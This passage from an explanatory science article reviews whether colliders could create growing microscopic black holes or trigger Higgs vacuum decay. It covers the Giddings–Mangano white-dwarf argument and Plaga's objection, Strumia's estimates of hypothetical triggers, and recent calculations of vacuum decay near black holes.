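Most such black holes would start with an electric charge, because the quarks that form them are charged. Electric forces would stop a charged one inside the Earth if its mass was below about 7,000 GeV, and inside the Sun if it was heavier. Cosmic rays would have been making these black holes for billions of years, and the Earth and the Sun have survived, so charged black holes cannot be dangerous. The remaining danger comes from black holes that lose their charge but never evaporate. This is an odd combination, because they would be expected to lose charge through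 quantum effects very similar to those behind Hawking radiation.

Most neutral black holes from the LHC would also leave the Earth, because they would move faster than its escape velocity of 11 kilometres per second. Giddings and Mangano assumed that a few would be slow enough to stay.

### How a stable microscopic black hole would grow

At first the black hole would be much smaller than an atom. As it moved through rock, it could capture a nucleus only if it passed close enough for its gravity to overcome the electric forces holding the nucleus in place. Once this distance exceeded the size of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, many atoms could flow in together, a process called Bondi accretion.

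How fast the black hole grows depends mainly on the crossover distance, beyond which gravity follows the ordinary inverse-square law. At shorter distances, the extra dimensions make gravity much stronger, so the black hole grows quickly. Beyond the crossover, gravity is so weak that a small black hole attracts very little matter.

Giddings and Mangano chose the assumptions that gave the fastest growth in the Earth. They assumed that the black hole swallowed every captured nucleus whole, that it kept moving at the escape velocity during the first phase, and that the Earth's interior later flowed towards it like a frictionless liquid. For dense stars, they instead chose the assumptions that gave the slowest growth.

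| Extra dimensions | Shortest time to grow in the Earth | Longest time for a dense star to survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1, strongly warped | hundreds of thousands of years | a few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 2 | tens of thousands of years | a few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 3 | 6 billion years or more | 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 4 to 7 | about 100 billion years | 10 million years (neutron star) |

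The strength of gravity changes with position along a warped extra dimension. A single extra dimension without warping would have to be so large that people would already have noticed its effect on gravity.

With four or more extra dimensions, the crossover to ordinary gravity lies inside an atom or close to its edge. Most of the black hole's growth would therefore happen under ordinary gravity and would take longer than the roughly five billion years the Sun has left. With three, growth would also take longer than that, and in that time the black hole would release heat at a far lower rate than the 40 trillion watts that already flow out of the Earth's interior. The cases with one or two extra dimensions are the dangerous ones, and the Earth's survival so far does not rule them out.

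### Why old stars rule out the dangerous cases

A white dwarf, the remnant of a star like the Sun, can have the Sun's mass in a ball about as wide as the Earth. Matter this dense can stop a neutral black hole that would pass through an ordinary star. Slowing one down typically takes about three million kilometres of matter as dense as the Earth, but only about 1.5 kilometres at the centre of a dense white dwarf. The heaviest black holes need much longer distances, so Giddings and Mangano calculated stopping distances separately for each mass and number of dimensions. White dwarfs of the Sun's mass or slightly more could stop all the black holes that might threaten the Earth.

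Cosmic rays would also produce enough of these black holes. Even if all high-energy cosmic rays were iron nuclei, which are less effective than protons at producing them, a white dwarf would capture more than 5,000 in ten million years.

The same black hole would grow about 19,000 times faster in a white dwarf than in the Earth. If it could consume the Earth within five billion years, it would consume a white dwarf within about 300,000 years. Strong magnetic fields drain energy from incoming cosmic rays, so the argument works only for white dwarfs with weak fields. Giddings and Mangano list eight suitable stars, several of them more than a billion years old.

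Their result can also be expressed as a distance. A black hole could threaten the Earth before the Sun dies only if the crossover distance were larger than about 20 nanometres. The survival of white dwarfs rules out any crossover distance above about 1.5 nanometres, which includes every dangerous case.

Neutron stars are even denser, but their strong magnetic fields would prevent most sufficiently energetic cosmic rays from making black holes there. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered neutron stars that orbit another star. Cosmic rays would hit the companion and make neutral black holes, some of which would fly into the neutron star because its magnetic field would not affect them. This evidence is weaker if most high-energy cosmic rays are heavy nuclei, but it is needed only if there are four or more extra dimensions, in which case the Earth would be safe anyway.

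Ord and colleagues cite the study as a good example of limiting a risk with several arguments. The Moon's survival does not exclude the danger that somebody might catch a strangelet produced in a collision and slow it down. The evidence from white dwarfs covers the equivalent danger for black holes, because white dwarfs already slow them down.

### The objection from a warped dimension

The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga objected that Hawking radiation might be weak at first instead of absent. In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008), he used a model with one warped extra dimension, in which a small black hole evaporates slowly but radiates more as it grows. In his example, a black hole trapped in the Earth reaches about a kilogram within a few milliseconds. It then emits 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, and the pressure of this radiation keeps it from growing further.

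Such a black hole would not swallow the Earth, but it would release more heat than the 3 × 10¹⁶ watts that might start a runaway greenhouse effect. In a white dwarf, it would add only about a ten-thousandth of the heat the star already gives off, so astronomers would not notice it. If Plaga were right, the survival of white dwarfs would therefore not show that the Earth is safe.

Giddings and Mangano (2008) replied in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* that Plaga's figure for the radiated power was too high by a factor of 10²³. The standard power of Hawking radiation depends on a black hole's radius, and at the radius in the example, about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, it is a tenth of a microwatt. Plaga had used the ordinary relation between mass and radius where it does not hold, so his model, which was supposed to weaken the radiation, made it far stronger than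 Hawking's theory predicts. With so little radiation, nothing would stop the black hole from consuming a white dwarf, and the original argument would still apply.

Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms had developed the model that Plaga used. With Sergio Fabi, they then calculated both growth and evaporation in *Possibility of Catastrophic Black Hole Growth in the Warped Brane-World Scenario* (2009), and found that evaporation soon becomes faster than accretion. Evaporation increases in proportion to the mass, while accretion falls because a moving black hole slows down as it gets heavier and sweeps through less matter.

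The result depends on the model's critical mass, above which ordinary gravity takes over. A black hole's lifetime increases as the cube of the critical mass. If the critical mass is 1,000 kilograms, a black hole grows for about a billionth of a second, reaches 10⁻²¹ kilograms and evaporates after travelling about seven millimetres. If the critical mass is less than about 100 kilograms, the black hole never grows. Casadio and colleagues argue from laboratory tests of gravity that the critical mass can be at most about one kilogram.

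Plaga had assumed 190,000 kilograms, which gives a lifetime of about two seconds. The calculations by Casadio and colleagues go up to only 10,000 kilograms, so they refute his example only if their limit on the critical mass is right. They also rely on an approximate description of black holes in a single model. Giddings and Mangano's reply is stronger because the error they found in the power does not depend on the critical mass limit.

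Another of Plaga's objections is harder to settle. The stopping calculations assume that a black hole has at least three times the true Planck energy, because the usual theory becomes unreliable below that. A lighter one might interact too weakly for a white dwarf to stop it, and nobody can calculate its behaviour without a quantum theory of gravity. But it could threaten the Earth only if it also lost its charge and never decayed, and both Hawking's calculation and the more general argument from quantum theory imply that it would decay.

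## Triggering vacuum decay with engineered fields

Triggering vacuum decay, the collapse of empty space into a state of lower energy, might take far less energy than the 9 × 10²⁷ joules or more contained in a black hole heavy enough to grow inside the Earth. If space is unstable in the way current measurements suggest, about 500 joules could be enough, roughly the energy of four fastballs. But this energy would have to fit into a region billions of times smaller than a proton, in a form that no known natural process produces.

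Quantum fields fill empty space, which physicists call the vacuum. Quanta Magazine's *Vacuum of Space to Decay Sooner Than Expected (but Still Not Soon)* compares the vacuum to a control board on which every field has a default setting. A small change in a field's value creates a particle, such as a photon in the electromagnetic field. Most fields have a default value of zero, but the Higgs field's is about 246 GeV (physicists measure this field in units of energy). The Higgs field gives electrons, quarks and some other particles their mass. Physicists at the LHC discovered its particle, the Higgs boson, in 2012.

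A vacuum is metastable if small disturbances of its fields die away but other field values have lower energy. An energy barrier separates the two states. If the Higgs field has a lower-energy state, space everywhere holds energy that a trigger could release.

### The critical bubble

The July 2026 essay *Destroying the universe* compares the process to bubbles forming in a fizzy drink. Once someone opens the bottle, the dissolved carbon dioxide is more stable as a gas. But a gas bubble, like a strangelet, needs energy to form its surface, so very small bubbles dissolve again and larger ones grow.

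Suppose that a bubble of lower-energy vacuum has a radius R and a thin wall with an energy of σ per square metre, and that each cubic metre inside has ΔV less energy than the space outside. Making the bubble takes

energy = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ΔV.

The cost of the wall grows as R² and the energy gained inside grows as R³, so the total rises at first and then falls. It reaches its maximum at

R = 2σ/ΔV, where E = 16πσ³/3ΔV².

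This is the critical bubble. A smaller bubble loses energy by shrinking and a larger one by growing, so a trigger has to supply only E, however much energy the growing bubble later releases. Doubling the wall tension σ multiplies E by eight, while doubling ΔV divides it by four.

A bubble of radius 3σ/ΔV has no net energy because the two terms cancel, so it can appear by quantum tunnelling without any trigger. A metastable vacuum decays naturally in this way, but the probability is exponentially suppressed.

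The formulas hold only if the wall is much thinner than the bubble, which requires the two vacua to have nearly the same energy. The Higgs field probably does not meet this condition, so the 500-joule figure comes from a separate calculation.

### What decay would do

The energy released inside a growing bubble accelerates its wall to nearly the speed of light. Inside the bubble, the Higgs field would have a much higher value, making fundamental particles much heavier. According to Quanta Magazine, gravity would then pull them together more strongly than the other forces hold them apart, and atoms would collapse.

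Nothing would survive for long inside a bubble of new vacuum. Coleman and De Luccia (1980), in *Gravitational effects on and of vacuum decay*, included gravity in the theory and concluded that the interior would probably collapse into a singularity. They called vacuum decay "the ultimate ecological catastrophe" because it would end chemistry as well as life, and the collapse ruled out the hope that some other kind of life might later arise in the new vacuum. Espinosa, Giudice and colleagues found in *The cosmological Higgstory of the vacuum instability* (2015) that the singularity never catches up with the bubble's wall, so the bubble keeps expanding and the collapse would not protect anyone outside.

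Light from the bubble's wall would arrive only just before the wall itself, so it would give almost no warning. Sengupta, Stojkovic and Dai (2025), in *The Signals of Doomsday I*, consider whether friction with gas between the stars could slow the wall a little. If a bubble formed a million light-years away and its wall moved one kilometre per second slower than light, its light would arrive about three years before the wall. Whether real gas could slow the wall that much depends on how strongly the gas and the wall interact, which their model has to assume.

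### Why the Higgs field may be unstable

At very high values h of the Higgs field, its energy density is approximately

V = λh⁴/4,

where λ measures how strongly the field interacts with itself. The mass of the Higgs boson, 125.2 GeV, implies that λ is about 0.13 at ordinary energies. But λ changes with h because of the other fields. The top quark, the heaviest known particle at about 172.5 GeV, interacts most strongly with the Higgs field and drives λ down. If λ falls below zero, so does the energy density, and a state with lower energy than the present vacuum exists.

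A heavier Higgs boson would raise the starting value of λ, and a lighter top quark would make λ fall more slowly. With the measured masses, λ becomes negative at around 10¹⁰ GeV, about 700,000 times the LHC's record collision energy, though the exact point is uncertain. When Hiller, Höhne and colleagues included further quantum corrections in *Vacuum Stability in the Standard Model and Beyond* (2024), they found that the energy density turns negative near 5 × 10¹¹ GeV. By their calculation, λ never falls much below −0.016.

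In the Standard Model, the theory that describes all known particles and forces except gravity, the vacuum is very close to the boundary between stable and metastable. Hiller and colleagues calculated how much each measured quantity would have to change to make the vacuum stable if the others kept their central values.

| Quantity | Measured value | Value needed for stability | Distance in standard deviations |
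|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs mass | 125.20 ± 0.11 GeV | above 127.85 GeV | 24 |
| Strength of the strong force | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | above 0.1213 | 3.7 |
| Top mass, from how often collisions produce top quarks | 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV | below 171.10 GeV | 1.9 |
| Top mass, from reconstructed decays | 172.57 ± 0.29 GeV | below 171.10 GeV | 5.1 |

The last two rows give very different results for the same quantity. Reconstructing decays gives a more precise mass, but that mass is a setting in the programs that simulate the collisions. *Stability of the Higgs Potential in the Standard Model and Beyond* (Steudtner, 2024) cites an estimate that this setting may differ from the mass used in the stability calculation by about 0.5 GeV. That is nearly twice the quoted uncertainty, so the distance of 5.1 standard deviations overstates the case for instability.

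Newer results favour a metastable vacuum but do not yet exclude a stable one. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (Baer and Barger, November 2026) gives 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV as the highest top-quark mass for a stable vacuum. The Particle Data Group's average of top-quark masses inferred from production rates, 172.1 ± 0.6 GeV, is within one standard deviation of that limit. Another analysis, which allows for the brief binding of top quarks to their antiparticles, gives 172.81 ± 0.26 GeV, about 2.6 standard deviations above the limit.

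Measuring the top mass to within 0.2 or 0.3 GeV could settle the question if the central value stayed the same. A future electron-positron collider could measure it even more precisely. But all these calculations assume that no undiscovered particle changes λ at energies up to 10¹⁰ GeV. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the SM* (Bosse, Hiller and colleagues, 2026) shows that one additional type of particle that interacts moderately with the Higgs field could make the vacuum stable.

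### How long the vacuum should last

If nobody triggers it, decay by tunnelling is extraordinarily slow. The rate is roughly proportional to

e^(−8π²/3|λ|),

with λ taken at the very high field values where tunnelling is easiest. For λ = −0.010 the exponent is about −2,630, and for λ = −0.012 it is about −2,190. A change of only 0.002 in λ therefore makes decay 10¹⁹⁰ times faster, which is why careful estimates can differ by hundreds of powers of ten.

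*Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model* (Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz, 2017) estimates the lifetime of the universe at 10¹⁶¹ years, with 95 per cent confidence that it is more than 10⁶⁵ years. The universe is now about 10¹⁰ years old.

Baratella, Nemevšek and colleagues (2024), in *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability*, found that earlier calculations had counted some fluctuations of the fields behind the weak nuclear force too many times. Correcting this raised the calculated decay rate from 10⁻⁸⁷⁷ to 10⁻⁸⁷¹ per billion years in each cubic gigaparsec (a cube with sides of 3.3 billion light-years). Quanta Magazine had reported an earlier version of the result, in which decay came 10,000 times sooner rather than a million times sooner.

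The correction makes no practical difference. The uncertainty in the strong force alone could change the exponent of −871 by 200 or 300 in either direction. The visible universe contains about 10,000 cubic gigaparsecs, so the chance that a bubble has formed anywhere in it since the Big Bang is below 10⁻⁸⁶⁰ at the central estimate.

### The smallest trigger

A trigger would supply the energy to go over the barrier, so the field would not have to tunnel through it. Alessandro Strumia, a physicist at the University of Pisa, worked out how much it would take. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, begins with an estimate that needs only a few lines. (A 2026 revision, prepared with the help of the AI systems Claude and ChatGPT, adds a new scheme for building the trigger.)

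Suppose that the Higgs field has a high value h within a region of radius r and its normal value outside. In the units particle physicists use, which set the speed of light and ħ to 1, changing the field over a distance r costs an energy of about 4πrh². The lower state inside releases about 4π|λ|r³h⁴. For the region to grow instead of dissolving, two conditions must hold. The field must be past the top of the barrier, at about 10¹⁰ GeV, and the energy released must be at least as large as the cost. The second condition gives

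r ≥ 1/(h√|λ|).

Putting the smallest allowed radius into the cost gives the least energy:

E ≈ 4πh/√|λ|.

A Higgs boson confined to a region of radius r has an energy of about 1/r. Dividing the total energy by this amount gives the number of bosons:

N ≈ 4π/|λ|.

For |λ| = 0.01, these formulas give 200 joules and about 1,300 Higgs bosons. Strumia then solved the field's equations numerically. The lowest-energy arrangement, a static ball balanced between growth and collapse, takes about 500 joules and contains roughly 2,300 bosons within a radius of about 2.6 × 10⁻²⁵ metres. Arrangements with fewer bosons need more energy, and none works with far fewer than 1,000.

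The energy needed is proportional to the field value h at which the barrier lies. If the instability begins near 5 × 10¹¹ GeV instead of 10¹⁰ GeV, the trigger needs about 20,000 joules, which is still no more than the energy in half a gram of petrol.

The obstacle is the energy density required, which in the critical region would be roughly 10⁴⁰ times that of a collision between gold nuclei at RHIC. The energy must also be in the Higgs field alone, with all the bosons overlapping to form one smooth wave.

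Strumia simulated such a wave as a spherical shell of about 1,000 Higgs bosons converging on its centre. In one run the field at the centre rose well above the top of the barrier, but the bubble was slightly too weak and dissolved into an outgoing wave. A slightly stronger wave produced a bubble that kept growing.

### Why two particles are not enough

Two particles colliding with a total energy of 3 × 10¹² GeV would have the 500 joules needed to trigger vacuum decay. A collider that reached this energy would still almost certainly fail to trigger it, because the energy would have to turn into more than a thousand Higgs bosons in one particular coordinated state.

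A wave of many overlapping bosons behaves almost like a classical wave, such as a radio signal. Two colliding particles are in a very different state, and in quantum theory a jump between such different states is extremely unlikely. In the simplest case, where the bosons do not interact, the overlap between empty space and a wave of N bosons is e⁻ᴺ, or about 10⁻⁴³⁴ for 1,000 bosons.

Adding energy to the collision helps less than one might expect, because a growing bubble forms in two steps. The particles' energy must first turn into a small bubble, which must then tunnel to the size at which it can grow. Extra energy makes the second step easier but the first harder, because the small bubble must be larger. The physicist Mikhail Voloshin calculated both steps for bubbles with thin walls and found that, at the critical energy, the exponent suppressing the process is still about 16 per cent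 of its value for natural decay. Additional energy does not remove this remaining suppression.

For the Higgs field, Strumia argues that even this partial gain disappears. In a simplified model with a thick wall, the two effects cancel exactly. The model assumes the shape of the bubble, so it does not prove the result, but more detailed work on other fields suggests the same. In *False Vacuum Decay Induced by Particle Collisions*, Kuznetsov and Tinyakov calculated the suppression for a similar field with a thick-walled bubble. Almost all of the suppression remained up to about the energy of the critical bubble, though they left open whether it might vanish at high enough energy.

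Models with only one dimension of space are easier to solve at higher energies. *Instanton-like transitions at high energies in (1+1) dimensional scalar models* found that decay caused by two particles stays exponentially suppressed however energetic they are. Demidov and Levkov, in *High-energy limit of collision-induced false vacuum decay* (2015), found that the suppression weakens as the collision energy rises to a certain level, then stays constant. Any energy above that level stays with the colliding particles.

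One proposed exception, called "Higgsplosion", is that a collision might be likely to produce a thousand Higgs bosons at once. In the usual approximate calculation, the probability of producing N bosons contains a factor of N!, the product of all whole numbers up to N, which eventually grows faster than the other factors shrink. But the probability becomes large only where the approximation is no longer valid. Strumia cites a later calculation that is valid in this range and gives an exponentially suppressed probability.

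### Heat and dense matter

Colliding many particles instead of two would create a very hot fireball, which might push the Higgs field over the barrier, but the heat would also raise the barrier. In a hot mixture of particles, the Higgs field behaves as if it had an extra mass proportional to the temperature, which pulls it back towards low values.

The resulting suppression is weaker than for natural decay, but it does not depend on how hot the fireball is. For λ = −0.01, the formula Strumia uses gives a suppression factor of e⁻⁶⁶⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸⁷. Many physicists think the early universe was hotter than 10¹⁰ GeV and survived. But direct evidence goes back only to temperatures of a few thousandths of a GeV, according to the essay, so the argument that a fireball is safe rests on theory rather than on this history.

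Compressing cold matter would not work either. Most particles get heavier as the Higgs field rises, so filling a region with matter increases the energy needed for a high field value there. According to the essay, even the core of a neutron star is not nearly dense enough to shift the field noticeably.

### What cosmic rays can and cannot show

The most energetic cosmic rays have energies of about 2 × 10¹¹ GeV. When one hits a stationary proton, the collision energy is only about 600,000 GeV, or roughly 45 times the LHC's record. Two of them colliding head-on in space could reach the energy of the Higgs instability, and Hut and Rees's counting method suggests such collisions have happened at least occasionally in the visible universe.

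Strumia thinks such collisions have happened much more often. Cosmic rays probably gain their energy in compact places, such as the surroundings of strongly magnetised neutron stars or giant black holes, where crowding makes them more likely to collide. Depending on the source, this could multiply the number of collisions by between a million and 10⁵⁹. The range is so wide because nobody has identified the sources.

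None of this would have endangered the vacuum. Even on the most favourable assumptions, there have been fewer than e¹⁶⁰ (about 3 × 10⁶⁹) such collisions. If each had a roughly 10⁻⁴³⁴ chance of starting a decay, the total chance is below 10⁻³⁶⁰.

The survival of the universe provides no evidence that collisions of many particles are safe. If cosmic rays crowd together very densely at their sources, three of them may sometimes have collided at the necessary energy. But at 10¹⁰ GeV, each additional particle makes a simultaneous collision rarer by a factor of about 10⁴⁵, so a thousand have never collided at once. The cosmic-ray argument therefore covers ordinary colliders, even ones vastly more powerful than the LHC, but not a machine that made a thousand particles collide at once.

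### Building the wave from Higgs bosons

Theory allows a trigger that starts with enough particles in the right state, because the field could then cross the barrier without tunnelling. The question is whether anyone could prepare that state. (Some physicists also think that tiny black holes could trigger decay without it.)

Higgs bosons decay too quickly to store. One with an energy of 10⁹ GeV travels less than 0.0005 millimetres before it decays, so all of them would have to be made very close to where they are needed. Strumia considers arranging many colliders around a centre. In each, a muon (a heavier relative of the electron) would collide with its antiparticle at a small angle and produce one fast Higgs boson aimed at the centre.

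Each muon beam would need nearly 150,000 times the energy of an LHC beam. According to the essay, nothing in principle prevents this, but a straight accelerator would have to be an estimated 25 times as long as the distance to the Moon. Lower energies would not make the task easier, because triggering vacuum decay with Higgs bosons of about 1,000 GeV each would take around 10²¹ of them, and they would decay much sooner.

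Producing enough bosons is harder than reaching the energy. The exclusion principle limits how tightly muons can be packed into a beam, and present colliders are about 15 orders of magnitude below that limit. Even at the limit, only about one encounter in a hundred million would produce a Higgs boson, so making 1,000 would take about 10¹¹ nearly simultaneous encounters.

The bosons would also have to arrive at the same point. With 10⁹ GeV particles and beams as wide as today's, about a thousandth of a millimetre, each additional particle required makes the event about 10³⁷ times rarer. The exclusion principle does not apply to photons, so a photon collider could in theory avoid the packing limit. But the photons in laser beams typically have energies of a few electronvolts, a billion billion times too low.

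The essay adds two objections, the first of which concerns debris. Almost none of the encounters would make a Higgs boson, and many would produce other particles instead. If enough of these particles reached the centre, they would act like a hot fireball and strengthen the barrier. Strumia expects most of them to miss the centre because the geometry focuses only the Higgs bosons. According to the essay, the debris would probably ruin the arrangement anyway, but nobody has simulated it.

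The second objection concerns the quantum state and is harder to answer. In the wave that Strumia simulated, each boson is spread over the entire shell, and all parts of the shell move inwards together. A collision between two muons makes a boson in one place, travelling in one direction. Even if a thousand such bosons were aimed at the centre and all arrived, they would therefore match the required wave poorly.

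According to *Destroying the universe*, the muons would have to be spread over the shell in advance. Wherever a muon might appear, its antiparticle would have to appear in the same place with a matching momentum. The essay calls preparing even one such pair completely fantastical, and the trigger would need a vast number at once. The simulation begins with the wave already in place, so it does not show that the wave could be prepared.

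### Growing the wave inside electron beams

The 2026 revision describes a scheme in which four or more electron beams would meet at a point and keep flowing through it, instead of making Higgs bosons one at a time. The electrons would all be right-handed, meaning that their spin points in their direction of motion. Such electrons carry hypercharge, a property related to electric charge that the Higgs field also carries, but the force carried by W particles does not act on them.

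Enough hypercharge in one place would make the vacuum produce pairs of Higgs particles and antiparticles. The field would hold the particles at the centre and drive the antiparticles away. Each particle that settled at the centre would make others more likely to enter the same state, as photons do in a laser, so their number would grow exponentially. This would mostly answer the quantum-state objection, because the particles would form the wave without having to be arranged from outside.

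Several effects work against this growth. The concentrated charge also produces pairs of other particles, which partly cancel the charge. Top quarks collect at the centre and give the Higgs field a stabilising mass. Once the Higgs wave is strong, it begins to cancel the charge that makes it grow.

Strumia included these effects in a simulation and described the strength of the beams with a number, Z. At Z = 90, the field rose past the top of the barrier and then stopped growing, without triggering decay. At Z = 100, it produced a growing bubble after about 10⁻³⁰ seconds. This took about 20 million electrons with a total energy of about 1.6 × 10⁸ joules, roughly the energy in five litres of petrol. The electrons would carry most of that energy away with them.

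This machine is as unattainable as the other one. Each electron would need about 5 × 10¹⁰ GeV, about seven million times the energy of a proton in the LHC. At the rate of acceleration in the essay's muon machine, each beam would need an accelerator about three times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The beams would have to converge on a spot about 3 × 10⁻²⁵ metres in radius, with their electrons packed nearly as tightly as the exclusion principle allows.

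The calculation also leaves out collisions between the electrons, the resulting heat and other fields that might build up. Strumia estimates that a few per cent of the electrons would scatter as they crossed the centre. This scattering could change the outcome, since the simulation used favourable settings and a difference of about a tenth in Z decided its result. According to the paper, only a full calculation can establish whether the scheme would work.

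This conclusion is still more open than the essay's, which is that the Standard Model lacks the right tools for making the required state. The essay examines the muon scheme in detail but not the electron beams. Its objection about debris may also apply to the beams, since the scattered electrons would produce the kind of heat that the simulation leaves out. Nobody has yet shown whether any arrangement of known particles could trigger decay.

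### Holding a bubble back

Strumia also asks whether anyone could control a bubble and use it as a source of energy. Most particles would be much heavier inside the bubble, so those outside would bounce off its wall and push the wall inwards. A sufficiently hot and dense bath of particles could in theory hold the wall still.

There would be extremely little time to stop the bubble. If the lower state lies just beyond the barrier, the bubble's wall, moving at nearly the speed of light, would reach about a tenth of a proton's radius in about 3 × 10⁻²⁵ seconds. By then the bubble would have released up to 10²⁸ joules, more than enough to boil the oceans. Soon afterward, holding it back would take more energy than it had released. If the lower state lies near the Planck energy instead, no bath of particles could stop the bubble.

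## Black holes as triggers of vacuum decay, and what experts expect

The machines proposed for triggering vacuum decay all have to put particles into one particular quantum state. A very small black hole might trigger the decay without that preparation, through its effect on the space around it.

In a fizzy drink, bubbles form on the sides of the bottle rather than throughout the liquid. *Destroying the universe* explains that a surface or imperfection supplies part of the bubble's boundary, so a smaller chance fluctuation is enough to start it. A black hole could similarly help a bubble of lower-energy vacuum form, because its gravity reduces the energy needed to form a bubble around it.

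A small black hole is also hot, and its Hawking radiation disturbs the Higgs field nearby. A one-kilogram black hole would have a temperature of about 10¹⁰ GeV, close to the field value at which the Higgs field may become unstable. It would evaporate in less than 10⁻¹⁶ seconds.

### The claim that decay is fast

In 2014 Ruth Gregory, Ian Moss and Benjamin Withers calculated that small black holes could make the vacuum decay quickly. The three concluded that black holes of up to a billion Planck masses, roughly 20 kilograms, might destabilise the vacuum before evaporating, according to *Dissipative Losses In Black Hole-Induced Vacuum Decay* (Geller and Telem, 2026). Gregory and Moss later applied the idea to the Higgs field with Philipp Burda.

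Their method comes from the theory of decay in a heat bath. In a bath at temperature T, the chance that a random fluctuation supplies the energy E of a critical bubble is roughly e^(−E/T). The method uses the black hole's Hawking temperature for T. A black hole gets hotter as it shrinks, so E/T falls towards zero and decay becomes almost certain.

Forming a critical bubble in the Higgs field takes about 500 joules. The temperature of a one-kilogram black hole corresponds to 1.7 joules per particle, so E/T is about 300. For a three-gram black hole, E/T is about 1, so bubble formation is hardly suppressed. This estimate ignores the black hole's gravity and the fact that heat raises the Higgs field's energy barrier. Every evaporating black hole eventually shrinks to three grams, so if the claim were right, a single one could destroy everything within reach of the bubble.

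### Hot surroundings or empty space

The formula e^(−E/T) applies to a black hole in thermal equilibrium (the Hartle–Hawking state), which absorbs as much radiation as it emits because its surroundings are equally hot. A real microscopic black hole would be in the Unruh state, radiating into much colder space.

In thermal equilibrium the heat is everywhere, so a bubble could form without the black hole. In empty space, the black hole's radiation weakens as it spreads out. A one-kilogram black hole is about 170 times narrower than the critical bubble, so its radiation is about 30,000 times less dense by the time it reaches the bubble's edge.

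Dmitry Gorbunov, Dmitry Levkov and Alexander Panin questioned the claim in 2017. According to *Vacuum Decay around Black Holes formed from Collapse* (Rossi, 2025), they objected that gravity should matter less as a black hole shrinks, even though its temperature rises.

In 2021 Andrey Shkerin and Sergey Sibiryakov used a simplified model with one dimension of space to compare a black hole in equilibrium with its surroundings and one in empty space. *False vacuum decay catalyzed by black hole in a heat bath* (Hu, Kamada and Shkerin, 2026) summarises their finding that the exponential suppression of decay disappears at high temperature in equilibrium, but can persist at every temperature around a black hole in empty space. In a separate 2022 paper, Strumia also argued that decay near small black holes remains exponentially suppressed, based on a calculation with thick-walled bubbles, the kind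 relevant to the Higgs field.

### The calculations of 2025 and 2026

Five papers between December 2025 and August 2026 tested different parts of the problem. The easiest way to compare their results is by the exponent B in the decay probability e^(−B), relative to its value in empty space without a black hole.

Rossi follows a black hole from its formation, starting with ordinary vacuum everywhere before a shell of matter collapses. Rossi also tried starting with a bubble already inside the collapsing matter, but the strong gravity near the black hole's edge removes the difference exponentially fast. The most likely route to decay has a single energy, and heat does not drive it. B falls at most to 0.87 of its empty-space value, for a black hole with about a quarter of the critical bubble's radius. For smaller black holes, B rises back to its empty-space value, and large black holes make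 decay slower.

Geller and Telem accept that heat can create bubbles. In their account, bubbles appear near the black hole's edge like any other Hawking radiation, and a small enough black hole should emit some that move fast enough to cross the energy barrier. But their simulations show that a fast bubble wall quickly loses energy by giving off waves in the field. In units where the speed of light is 1, the energy left is at most about

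4πσr³/δ,

where σ is the wall's energy per unit of area, δ its thickness and r the black hole's radius. The top of the barrier is at about (16π/27)σR², where R is the radius of the critical bubble.

As the black hole shrinks, the energy a bubble can keep falls as r³, but the height of the barrier doesn't change. Bubbles from the smallest black holes therefore still have to tunnel through the barrier, and they do so at almost the same rate as in empty space. B is lowest when a bubble keeps just enough energy to reach the top of the barrier. In that case, B is about 0.54 of its empty-space value if the wall's thickness is a hundredth of the bubble's radius.

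Rossi disagrees with Geller and Telem about how much black holes help trigger vacuum decay. For bubble walls thinner than about 4 per cent of the bubble's radius, Geller and Telem find a larger effect, and they attribute it to heat. The papers are not fully independent, since Rossi worked on an earlier version of Geller and Telem's project.

Hu and colleagues gave the black hole and its surroundings different temperatures in the one-dimensional model. If the surroundings stay at a fixed temperature while the black hole gets hotter, B levels off above zero. If both get hotter in proportion, B falls to zero. A barrier around the black hole holds back part of its radiation, so at very high temperatures the decay happens farther out. Radiation does not thin out with distance in one dimension, so the model should overestimate how much a real black hole would promote decay.

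Most of these calculations assume that the bubble is a sphere centred on the black hole. Gorbunov, Levkov and Maslov (2026), in *Thermal false vacuum decay near black holes is aspherical*, tested this assumption for a black hole in equilibrium, using a field that resembles the Higgs field at high values. A spherical bubble is the most likely kind only if the black hole's radius is below 0.194 ħ/mc, where m is the mass of the field's particle. Black holes with radii between 0.194 and 0.211 ħ/mc produce a bubble on one side. Above 0.211 ħ/mc, the field tunnels at a single point on the black hole's edge, with the same B as in empty space.

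Assuming a sphere therefore makes decay near larger black holes look slower than it is, but the assumption is accurate for the smallest and hottest ones in this model. Gorbunov and colleagues call for re-examining earlier decay rates, including those for isolated black holes. They leave the Higgs field itself for later work, partly because heat would change its barrier.

*False vacuum decay around black holes* (Gazizov, Gorbunov and Levkov, August 2026) calculates the decay around an evaporating black hole in three dimensions of space, without assuming a thin wall. In the paper's units, B is 91 in empty space. It falls to 48 for a black hole with a radius of 0.12 ħ/mc, then rises again as the black hole gets smaller. Extrapolating to zero size gives a value between 52 and 65. Gazizov and colleagues attribute the remaining suppression to the radiation thinning out with distance. For small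 black holes in thermal equilibrium with their surroundings, B does fall towards zero, but it also does so in an equally hot bath with no black hole.

| Calculation | Surroundings of the black hole | Main simplification | Lowest B (empty space = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gregory, Moss and colleagues | treated as equally hot | equilibrium formula | close to 0 |
| Rossi | empty space, after a collapse | thin, spherical wall | 0.87 |
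| Geller and Telem | empty space | thin, spherical wall | 0.54, if the wall is 1 per cent as thick as the bubble's radius |
| Hu and colleagues | at a fixed temperature | one dimension of space | levels off above 0 |
| Gorbunov and colleagues | equally hot | simplified Higgs-like field | close to 0 |
| Gazizov and colleagues | empty space | spherical bubble, simple field | 0.53 |

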